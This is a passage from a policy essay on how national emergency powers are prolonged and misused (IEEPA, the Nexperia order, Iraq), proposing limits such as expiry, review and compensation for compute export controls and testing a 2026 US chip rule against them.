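Until the 1970s, American law let national emergencies continue indefinitely. A Senate committee reported in 1973 that four were still in force and gave presidents access to some 470 special powers. The oldest dated from March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week to stop a panic. It worked very well, and people brought their money back when the banks reopened, but nobody ended the emergency. Another dated from the Korean War, and the Kennedy administration used it in 1963 to freeze Cuban assets.

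Since 1976, the US National Emergencies Act has required a president who declares an emergency to name the legal powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it sooner.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) followed in 1977. It lets a president block, regulate or prohibit almost any transaction in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

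The checks proved weak. The president can renew an emergency with a short notice, and for decades Congress mostly skipped its six-monthly reviews. At first, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes need the president's signature, so ending an emergency against his wishes now takes a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Lührmann and Rooney wrote at the time that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's had been, but that the declaration carried real risks.

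About 50 national emergencies were in force at the start of 2026, most of them under IEEPA, and more than 20 were at least a decade old. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. Defenders of these renewals can fairly say that most of them maintain sanctions against governments that are still hostile or abusive. That may be a good reason for sanctions, but a threat that has lasted for 40 years is not unusual, and Congress has had plenty of time to pass an ordinary law about it.

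### Export controls on borrowed authority

American export controls rested on declared emergencies for most of the years between 1990 and 2018. Their usual legal basis was the Export Administration Act of 1979, a temporary law that Congress repeatedly let lapse because its members couldn't agree on a replacement. When the Act expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and used IEEPA to keep the existing regulations in force. The threat he named was the unrestricted access foreigners would have to American goods and technology because the Act had expired.

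He and his successors renewed it every August for 17 years. During that time the Commerce Department kept licensing exports and re-exports of machine tools, electronics and many other goods, and foreign companies still had to comply.

A stopgap was reasonable in the first weeks, because without one American firms could have sold many kinds of sensitive equipment to anybody. But because it worked, it probably removed Congress's main reason to act, and a measure that might have been needed for only one autumn stayed in force through most of three presidencies.

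The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 finally gave the Commerce Department permanent authority to control exports without a declared emergency. The restrictions on AI chips that began in October 2022 rest mainly on this Act. American law therefore treats chip controls as ordinary regulation, even when people defend them as a response to an emergency. Americans' elected representatives voted on the Act, but it gives foreign buyers no say and exempts most licensing decisions from the usual kind of judicial review.

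Even this did not end the 2001 emergency. Presidents kept renewing it after 2018 because a few old sanctions provisions still depended on it.

### Tariffs by emergency

In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with each. Most goods from Canada and Mexico faced a duty of 25 per cent, and nearly every other trading partner faced at least 10 per cent. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent after several increases, two of them on consecutive days.

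The emergency over Brazil was even further from anything Congress could have had in mind in 1977. That July, Trump declared an emergency over the conduct of Brazil's government, including its prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro, and added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods.

American importers and states challenged the tariffs in court, and in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The administration had relied on two words in the Act, "regulate" and "importation", separated by 16 others. "Those words cannot bear such weight," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and when Congress has given presidents power over tariffs, it has done so explicitly and with limits. Three of the six justices in the majority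 added that courts should expect clear authority for such a large claim of power, even when a president invokes an emergency law. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs narrow but significant. It argues that domestic law has to do more to restrain unilateral tariffs because international trade law no longer does so reliably. The ruling is much less help to a foreign company that wants chips, because the justices did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were genuine emergencies, and they left in place the power to "prohibit" imports and exports. A president can still use IEEPA to ban a product, even though he or she can't use it to impose a 10 per cent tariff.

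The case took about a year. By then, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the government had collected more than $130 billion, and within hours of the judgment it had imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The court therefore pushed the president from a power with no limits on rate or duration to one that caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it.

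### The Dutch order against Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands, a supplier state, used an emergency law on the chip company Nexperia. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to the company under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The Dutch government (2025) called the order an exceptional measure for situations where nothing else would protect critical interests.

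Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He believed that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and know-how to his own foreign company, and planned to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. The order let the minister block such transfers while ordinary production continued. *Government intervention*, by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, notes that the order could last at most a year.

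Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, asked Karremans which emergency he was relying on. They quoted the Act, under which a minister may issue any order that is necessary "in his judgement" to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. The minister therefore decides what is necessary and can act before an emergency begins. In written answers, Karremans said he had been in contact with the prime minister and several other ministers beforehand. He informed parliament two weeks after the order.

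On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, to step in. The court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under temporary management. On 4 October China began to require export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which cut and package silicon that the company makes in Europe. Customers ran short, and some had to stop production. Supplies began to recover after the United States and China announced a deal on 1 November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

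The day before the Dutch order, the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they owned. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the blacklist, so Nexperia stood to lose its American suppliers. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of coming sanctions (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The American controls may therefore have helped cause the danger that the Dutch government treated as an emergency.

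Nexperia had not recovered a year later. In November 2026, court-appointed officials said that its Chinese subsidiaries had in effect split off under Wingtech's control, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A Chinese court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. The Dutch court had ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the company or face fines of up to €300 million, and had let the officials look for new investors. Wingtech called the officials' plans expropriation.

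Karremans wanted to protect Europe's supply of basic chips, but in the short run Europe had a shortage. He maintains that without his order the European plants would soon have been gone, which cannot be tested. The court's measures also contributed to the split, and the court says his order played no part in its decision. Its measures seem better founded than his order. Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal* reports that an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court has recommended letting five of the rulings stand. The court had evidence from the company's own directors, heard both sides and ordered an investigation, whereas Karremans relied mainly on his own judgement. He gave way after seven weeks, once China had shown what it could withhold.

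### Iraq and the danger that wasn't there

The most damaging recent mistake about a looming catastrophe led to the invasion of Iraq. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. President Bush warned that it would be reckless to wait for final proof, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. Many sensible people accepted this precautionary argument.

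United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 as an independent check, with wide powers to search. By early March 2003 they had found no stockpiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that there was no sign of a revived weapons programme and that documents about an attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors asked for more time, but the invasion began on 20 March.

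An American-led search after the invasion found that Iraq had no such stockpiles and had given up its nuclear programme in 1991. In 2005 a commission that Bush had appointed concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Several agencies had relied on the same Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, whose stories about mobile biological laboratories were false, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, none of whom had voted for the governments that made the mistake, died violently in the following years.

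Chip controls are far less destructive than an invasion, and a government can reverse them. The evidence about AI is also more open than the evidence about Iraq was, since outside researchers can test many of the models. But the Iraq case is still a warning about the emergency argument. Leaders who say they can't wait for proof may also stop listening to the people gathering it, and imagining a terrible catastrophe can make weak evidence feel strong.

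In May 2003 Bush declared a national emergency over threats to Iraq's reconstruction. Presidents were still renewing it more than two decades later.

### Why the same failures recur

Legislators have good reason to write vague triggers for emergency powers, since they can't foresee every danger, but vague triggers make emergencies hard to end. If a law allows an emergency whenever there is "internal disturbance", almost any country will always have grounds to continue one. A trigger such as "a serious risk from advanced AI" would be at least as vague. No single event would show that the risk had passed, and each new generation of models would give officials a new reason to keep control of compute.

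Renewing an emergency becomes a habit because ending one is politically riskier. A president who ends an emergency may be blamed if something goes wrong the next month, but nobody blames him for signing the same notice as last year. When the emergency mostly restricts foreigners, the people with the best reason to object aren't his voters.

Governments also put emergency powers to new uses because using an existing power is easier than persuading a legislature to create one. Sterilisation targets and a tariff over the Bolsonaro trial had little to do with the dangers lawmakers had worried about, but the powers already existed. Control over chips would be especially tempting to use this way, since nearly every government wants them. A licensing office set up to find dangerous training runs could soon be used to help win concessions on farm exports.

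When the misuse stopped, it was usually because someone had the standing to resist it. Indians voted Indira Gandhi out, and American importers sued. Outsiders mostly have to rely on their own governments to retaliate, and few governments can. China could halt European car production within weeks, and it got the Dutch order suspended. Malaysia or Brazil would have much less to withhold from the United States, so even a badly mistaken chip control might stay in force against them for years.

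### The successes nobody remembers

A defender of emergency powers can object that this list selects the worst cases. The Reichstag fire is far better remembered than a flood after which a governor took over some boats, moved people to high ground and returned to ordinary government. When emergency powers prevent a disaster, it can also be harder to show that they were needed. If Roosevelt's bank holiday had come too late, textbooks would cite the collapse as proof that he should have acted sooner.

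The objection is partly right. At least 137 countries declared emergencies over three decades, so dictatorship can't be the usual result. Even if Lührmann and Rooney's higher estimate is correct, most emergencies may have done democracy no lasting harm. Anyone who used Weimar to estimate the chance that chip controls would end in tyranny would put it far too high.

But the losses from a long economic emergency are also easy to forget, because they are small, scattered and mostly abroad. There is no record, for example, of the sales that foreign firms never made between 2001 and 2018 because of a rule that rested on an expired law. The statistical studies partly correct for this, because they count little-known emergencies along with notorious ones, and they still found no sign that stronger powers saved more lives.

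Most of the forgotten successes were also short responses to dangers with a recognisable end, such as a bank run, a flood or an epidemic. Roosevelt needed to close the banks for about a week. Defenders of compute controls are asking for longer-lasting powers, more like those of the Iranian emergency, against a danger with no obvious end.

For the break-even calculation, this record suggests a fairly low value for q, the chance of permanent and abusive control, at least in a country whose courts and elections still work. It suggests a high value for E, the harm from exclusion, because emergency measures against foreigners often outlast their original purpose. An official who proposes a two-year restriction on chips should probably estimate E as if the restriction will last twenty years.

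## Limits that could make an emergency claim acceptable

If a restriction planned for two years can easily last for twenty, the people it affects have good reason to demand limits before it starts. Human rights law has the most developed set of such limits. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, lets a government suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must notify the other members immediately. It may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery.

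According to the International Commission of Jurists, 31 experts in international law met in Sicily in 1984 to work out how governments should interpret such clauses. The United Nations circulated their text as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985). The text isn't a treaty, but it is much more detailed than Article 4.

Both texts govern how a state treats people under its own jurisdiction. The Malaysian operator is not under the supplier state's jurisdiction in the ordinary sense, and the Covenant gives nobody a right to buy chips, so the state can refuse him without breaching Article 4. The limits are still a useful model, because a government that accepts them for its own voters has trouble explaining why it should accept fewer for people who cannot vote it out.

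### A stated trigger

Before a supplier state uses any emergency power, it should have to name the facts that would justify declaring an emergency. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. National law must also set out in advance how to declare an emergency. India's use of "internal disturbance" as a ground for declaring an emergency shows why the trigger must be precise.

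The easiest way to evade this limit is to write a trigger that is always met. One check is whether officials can describe a realistic situation in which the trigger would no longer be met and the restriction would end. If they can't, the trigger doesn't limit the restriction. AI triggers agreed in advance and based on test results would work better.

The Siracusa Principles also allow governments to suspend a right only in response to an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", not on "apprehension of potential danger" alone. Most precautionary chip controls would fail that test today. But governments may limit many rights without suspending them, even in normal times, for public safety among other reasons, if the limit is lawful, proportionate, no stricter than necessary and open to challenge.

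The same two levels of evidence would suit controls on compute. Evidence of a credible danger could be enough to justify requiring owners to report where their large clusters are. Cutting a country off from advanced chips for years should require the kind of evidence a government needs to suspend a right.

### Last resort and proportionality

Last resort, which is also one of Orend's rules for supreme emergencies, requires a state to use a gentler measure wherever one would work. It guards against the habit of using whatever power is already available. The Siracusa Principles require officials to assess the need for each measure separately.

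A government can evade this by describing its goal so narrowly that only one measure could achieve it. For example, only a ban would keep chips out of Malaysia, but if the goal is to find out quickly when anyone there starts a dangerous training run, inspections and reporting might also work. A government can also make an offer that it knows others will refuse. A dated public record of each offer, including who refused it and why, would make both tricks easier to spot.

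Proportionality limits how severe a measure is, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. It would have ruled out India's sterilisation campaign. But, as with premise 5, it is a weak limit when the feared harm is human extinction.

The remedy is to compare each measure with the next gentler one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, reporting rules would remove 10 per cent of that risk, and a ban on sales to a whole region would remove 12 per cent. The reporting rules lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the ban by 0.6, so only the 0.1 point difference can justify the ban's extra harm. If the catastrophe is extinction, that difference equals 8 million expected deaths, but it is a sixth of what the ban's supporters might otherwise claim.

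### Non-discrimination

Buyers who pose the same risk should face the same rule, wherever they are. Without this limit, a safety measure can become a way to hold back a rival or reward an ally. Article 4 is weak on this point because it forbids discrimination "solely" on grounds such as race, sex and religion, but leaves nationality off the list. Nationality was left out partly because governments wanted to be able to treat enemy nationals differently in wartime.

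After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain declared an emergency and detained foreigners without trial if it suspected them of terrorism but couldn't deport them. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the detentions by eight votes to one. Most of the judges were willing to accept that there was an emergency. But some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, and the government was dealing with them without detaining them, so it could hardly claim that detaining foreigners was strictly necessary.

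A supplier state that relied on testing and audits for its own AI developers, but denied chips to foreign developers of similar systems, would have the same problem. It might try to hide the difference behind a seemingly neutral rule, such as exempting any developer its safety agency had inspected, while inspecting only domestic developers. The remedy is to let foreign developers qualify on the same terms.

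### Publicity

A government that suspends rights under the Covenant must notify the other members and explain why. Under the Siracusa Principles, the notice must include the legal texts, the emergency's starting date and planned length, the facts that led to it, and the expected effect on people's rights. A supplier state could publish the same information about a chip restriction. Publicity makes it harder for officials to expand a power unnoticed and gives others a stated commitment against which to judge their actions.

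Governments often ignore this duty to notify. In April 2020 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, complained that several states had taken emergency measures against Covid-19 without notifying anyone. Others can publish a notice too vague to be useful. Under the Siracusa Principles, a government that fails to notify may lose legal defences it would otherwise have had. A simpler rule for chips would be that a restriction has no effect abroad until the state has published its reasons.

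If some evidence has to stay secret, officials can still publish the claim that it supports.

### Expiry and the rising majority

Emergencies that never end are usually addressed with expiry clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A chip restriction should state exactly what expires, including the refusals, any list of barred buyers and the conditions on chips already sold. Otherwise a ban might lapse while the Malaysian operator still needed American permission to resell the chips he had bought while it was in force. Reporting duties could continue under ordinary law.

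An expiry date does little if renewal is easy. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. He was writing about emergency powers after a major terrorist attack, and his rule works like this:

1. The executive may act alone for a week or two, while the legislature meets.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then keep the emergency going for about two months.
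3. The next two months require 60 per cent of the votes.
4. The two months after that require 70 per cent.
5. Every later renewal requires 80 per cent.

By the last stage, 88 of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives could end an emergency. Under current American law, even a large majority may be unable to end one against the president's wishes. South Africa has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 per cent for later ones.

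A government could get round the rule by ending one emergency and declaring another, as Hungary's did in 2022, so a new declaration should require new facts. A dominant party may also have enough votes to pass some stages alone. Hungary's governing alliance had just won 135 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough for the 60 per cent stage but not the 70 per cent stage.

The main problem with applying Ackerman's rule to chip controls is that it protects only people who have at least a few representatives in the legislature. Brazilians and Malaysians have none in the US Congress, where 80 per cent of members might willingly renew a restriction on foreigners for decades.

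The people excluded from compute would need votes of their own. Renewal could require the approval of both the supplier state's legislature and a council of affected countries. With 20 members, all voting, the council would work as follows:

| Renewal | Share needed | Votes to renew | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 11 | 10 |
| Second | 60% | 12 | 9 |
| Third | 70% | 14 | 7 |
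| Later ones | 80% | 16 | 5 |

If China had a seat, it would need four allies to end a restriction even at the last stage. Members might fear losing their own chips if they voted against the supplier state, so the ballot should be secret.

A harder objection is that the rule suits emergencies that fade, while the danger from AI may grow. Five countries could then end a restriction just as it became most necessary. Longer periods between votes would help a little. But if the danger lasts for years, governments also have time to agree on a treaty, and the supplier state would have a reason to negotiate one because it could lose a vote.

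### Whether expiry clauses work

One of the longest tests of an expiry clause is the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two. It then extended those two, along with a related power from 2004, four more times between 2009 and 2011.

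One of these powers let investigators obtain business records. Within three months of the 2006 renewal, a secret court allowed the government to use it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Most Americans learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about it. The powers were next due to expire on 1 June 2015. Congress let them lapse for a day, then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal, although investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun.

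The expiry clause did little for more than a decade, then forced a real change once people knew what the power was for. The earlier renewals show that an expiry date achieves little if the facts are secret.

Other countries' records are mixed too. Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, Britain passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act that was due to last six months. Parliament kept renewing and replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. Canada gave two of its 2001 counter-terrorism powers a five-year limit. Police had hardly used them, the government lacked a majority, and in 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let them expire. Parliament brought them back in 2013.

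Expiry clauses seem to work when people with votes want the power to end and know enough to argue for ending it. Foreign chip buyers have no vote in the United States and often lack the information, so an expiry date in American law would probably protect them less than it protects Americans.

### Independent review

Under the Siracusa Principles, a government's own view of what an emergency requires isn't conclusive. The legislature should review the measures regularly, and people affected by them should have a remedy. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* gives two conditions for holding anyone to account, so reviewers would need both information about what the government did and the ability to penalise it.

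In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a way to hold states accountable when they use force against a danger that isn't yet imminent. A state that wants to start a preventive war should first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the case after the war. That body would judge whether both sides had told the truth and whether the war had been proportionate.

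Whichever side was wrong would face a penalty. A state that started an unjustified war might owe compensation, and states that had opposed a justified one might have to help pay for reconstruction (Banta, 2018, *Grasping neither war nor peace*). If the Council blocked a war, the state that wanted to fight it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

Buchanan and Keohane also foresaw two ways a state might escape the penalties. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so it could put money in escrow beforehand. Iran did something similar in 1981, when it settled the hostage crisis with the United States and put $1 billion into an account for American claimants. A permanent member of the Security Council might veto the findings, so the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on them as procedural, because no member can veto a procedural vote.

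The scheme drew heavy criticism. Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, objects that a good procedure doesn't make the target liable to attack. A state that hasn't yet done anything may not have lost its right to be left alone, and force is rarely a last resort before aggression has begun. The objection applies even more clearly to harmless chip buyers. Reviewers can't make a bystander liable by agreeing that the danger is real, and can at most find that the danger justifies the harm.

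Lango (2005), in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, argues that the fallback coalition would break the UN Charter because it could start a war without the Security Council's approval. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough*, doubts that review would produce good decisions, because states have an incentive to get the answer wrong and to withhold intelligence, and a group can be as foolish as its members. A supplier state could also show reviewers only the tests that supported its case, so reviewers should be able to question AI developers directly and run their own tests.

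Banta objects that even with the proposed safeguards, a preventive war in Iraq would probably have done too much harm after the fighting ended. Chip controls also have later effects, which reviewers should count. A country that has lost its supply once may build its own chips, stop sharing information or join a rival bloc.

Buchanan replies that sceptics assume incentives will stay as they are today. A state that wants allies has a reason to accept review, since its promises alone won't convince potential allies. This reply is more persuasive for chips than for war. The United States can invade a small country alone, but it can't run the current chip controls without Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese cooperation. Those governments could refuse to enforce a restriction that nobody outside Washington had reviewed.

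### Reviewing a catastrophe that did not happen

If no catastrophe follows a chip control, there may be no evidence to show whether the control prevented one or was useless. The claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was easier to check, because investigators could search for them after the invasion.

A period without catastrophe is almost no evidence that the control works. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe over some period is 95 per cent if the control does nothing and 96 per cent if it works. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the control works should be only 50.3 per cent confident after the period passes without catastrophe.

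Buchanan and Keohane ask two questions about Iraq: whether the weapons existed, and whether there was good reason to believe they did. Reviewers of an emergency claim can learn more by separating these questions, because they can judge whether a state had good reason to expect an emergency even if none occurred. Before it acts, the supplier state could give an outside body a sealed file with its test results, intelligence and estimates, including any that weakened its case. Officials couldn't change the file later, and reviewers could compare it with what officials told the public.

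Reviewers could also check the steps leading to the feared catastrophe. If officials said that a broker was buying for a banned developer, his messages and bank records may show whether he was. If they cut off a data centre because of a dangerous model, its owner could be required to keep a copy of the model for independent testers. Some forecasts have dates, such as when a rival would finish a large cluster, and reviewers could check these once the date has passed. None of this proves that a catastrophe would have followed, but if a claim fails at several steps, the next one deserves less trust.

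For licences, a small experiment would be even better. Suppose officials refuse 400 applications because they think a quarter of the buyers would pass the chips to a banned developer. They could approve 40 of these applications at random and track the chips. If the officials are right, about ten of the 40 buyers should divert them. If only one does, the estimate was almost certainly too high, since a result that low would occur only about once in 7,000 tries if the estimate were correct.

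If the officials say that so few buyers cheated because they knew they were being monitored, then monitoring works, and refusal wasn't the last resort. It would be reckless to include a buyer who might cause a disaster with a single shipment, so the experiment should cover only orders too small for that.

Penalties for wrong forecasts need care, because a reasonable forecast can still fail to come true. An official who gives an event a 20 per cent chance hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't happen. Reviewers should look at many such forecasts and check whether about a fifth of the events happened. Governments should face heavy penalties only if they lied or hid evidence. The same limit should apply to opponents of a control, or small countries will be afraid to object. A government that acted honestly but wrongly would still owe something to the people it harmed.

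### Compensation or guaranteed access

Under the Siracusa Principles, a government must fully restore rights when an emergency ends, review the lasting effects and compensate people who suffered injustice. Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility also leaves room for compensation when a state successfully pleads necessity. Having to pay compensation makes officials notice harm they could otherwise ignore. If the Commerce Department had to pay for each delayed hospital scanner, it would probably refuse fewer harmless orders.

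A supplier state could evade this duty to compensate by paying late, undervaluing losses or demanding proof that few buyers could provide. Money is also a poor substitute for a medical system that a country can't buy anywhere else. Guaranteed access may be better. The ministry that can't import 5,000 chips could use the same computing power in a supervised data centre abroad.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs something similar for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. A country that meets the conditions can buy fuel from the reserve even if its usual suppliers have cut it off for political reasons.

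A supplier state could cut off remote access to chips more easily than it could take back fuel it had already delivered, and remote access could expose patients' data to a foreign company. A guarantee of access would be much more reliable if the data centre were in a third country and run by an operator that the supplier state couldn't order to disconnect customers.

### Whether limits can replace consent

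A supplier state might accept all these limits and still have nobody's permission to govern how foreigners use chips. Similarly, the law of military occupation requires an occupying army to keep order, look after civilians and respect most existing laws. An army that does all this treats people much better than one that doesn't, but it gains no right to the territory.

Requiring every person's consent would be too strict, since no government has that. Buchanan and Keohane don't require it of global institutions either. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they count an institution as legitimate if it avoids serious injustice, pursues its stated goals and provides benefits that people couldn't get without it. They also want it to be open about what it does and able to revise its goals and its terms of accountability, with input from everyone who has a proper stake in the outcome.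 A council of affected countries with real votes might meet that standard, but a US government department that wrote its own limits and could rewrite them would not.

The same paper describes a way for states to consent to intervention in advance. A democratic government could sign a contract allowing chosen states to intervene on its territory in defined cases, such as a violent coup. The government could revoke the contract at will, and nine members of the Security Council could cancel it without facing a veto. Buchanan and Keohane proposed this instead of their coalition of democracies, which they had come to doubt. Elected leaders answer to their own citizens, so the coalition might ignore the costs to foreigners, and China and Russia would probably see it as a hostile alliance.

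Malaysia might sign a similar contract for compute, allowing a supplier state to cut off a data centre in Malaysia if an outside panel confirmed that a model there had crossed an agreed danger line. Malaysia would have to give notice before revoking the contract, because it could otherwise withdraw on the day the panel met. Malaysians would then have a say through the government they elect. People in countries without free elections would have no such say, so their rulers' signature would be much weaker evidence of consent.

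Buchanan and Keohane suggest that other countries could encourage a state to sign by making signing a condition of joining a valuable trade arrangement. Using access to chips this way would come close to coercion. Lister warns that strong states sometimes extort "consent" from weaker ones, and that the resulting rules may not be legitimate. A fair offer would leave a country that declined it no worse off, with the same access to chips as before.

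Even without such consent, limits can make a wrong smaller, sometimes small enough for a real emergency to justify. The supplier state could then claim at most that a particular restriction was justified for the time being, not that it had a right to rule, and it would have to make the case again at each renewal.

### A checklist

These questions test a particular restriction:

1. **Trigger:** Did the state name the facts that justify the restriction in advance, and could they stop being true?
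2. **Last resort:** Is there a dated record of gentler measures that it tried or offered?
3. **Proportionality:** Does the extra safety, compared with the next gentler measure, outweigh the extra harm?
4. **Non-discrimination:** Would the state's own companies face the same rule if they posed the same risk?
5. **Publicity:** Has the state published its reasons, the planned length and the expected effects abroad?
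6. **Expiry:** Does everything end on a fixed date unless a growing majority, including the people excluded, renews it?
7. **Independent review:** Can outsiders see the original evidence and penalise a government that lied?
8. **Compensation or access:** Do harmless buyers get paid, or get computing power that the state can't switch off?
9. **Consent:** Did the countries affected agree to the power beforehand, and could they safely have refused?

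## Existing and proposed compute controls tested against the limits

Malaysian data-centre operators and Brazilian universities now have to deal with an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and names both countries. It is the best available test of the checklist because it is already in force. Three proposals from 2025 would go much further.

### The American rule of November 2026

The rule's text is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The bureau writes "Super Intelligence" where most people write "AI" because an executive order told federal agencies to use that name.

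One part of the rule concerns data centres that rent out computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still use ones in another country over the internet. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

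Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s.

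A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that some developers had reached by 2025. An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips across sites, because linked data centres count as one.

If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if the chips were bought second-hand. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Officials consider applications case by case, and the requirement doesn't apply to the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media.

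Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says it chose these countries because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up somewhere the United States has forbidden. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports certain information. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

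The bureau also warns that if governments "tolerate evasion" of the rule, it may restrict imports from their countries, require new chip licences, downgrade their export status or blacklist foreign companies involved. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they made for a designer in certain countries isn't meant for AI.

### The rule it replaced

The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies would have faced few restrictions, and embargoed countries would have got almost nothing. About 120 countries in between, including all five that the new rule names, would each have had a limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, although approved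 companies could have installed more. Each buyer could also have ordered the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without it counting towards the country's limit. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement followed protests from industry and American partners and allies.

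The Diffusion Rule would have affected many more countries than the new rule, but it would have given most of them limits they could plan for. A Brazilian university could have known before it applied that its order of 200 chips was within the limit. The new rule leaves most countries outside the embargoed group free to buy chips for customers elsewhere, but the five countries it names need Washington to approve each licence.

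### Legal basis and duration

"Interim final" rules take effect before the public can comment on them, and agencies often use them in emergencies, as Johnson notes. But the Commerce Department issued this rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it skip the usual notice and comment without declaring an emergency. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

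An interim final rule stays in force until the agency changes or withdraws it. This rule's summary gives no end date for the controls.

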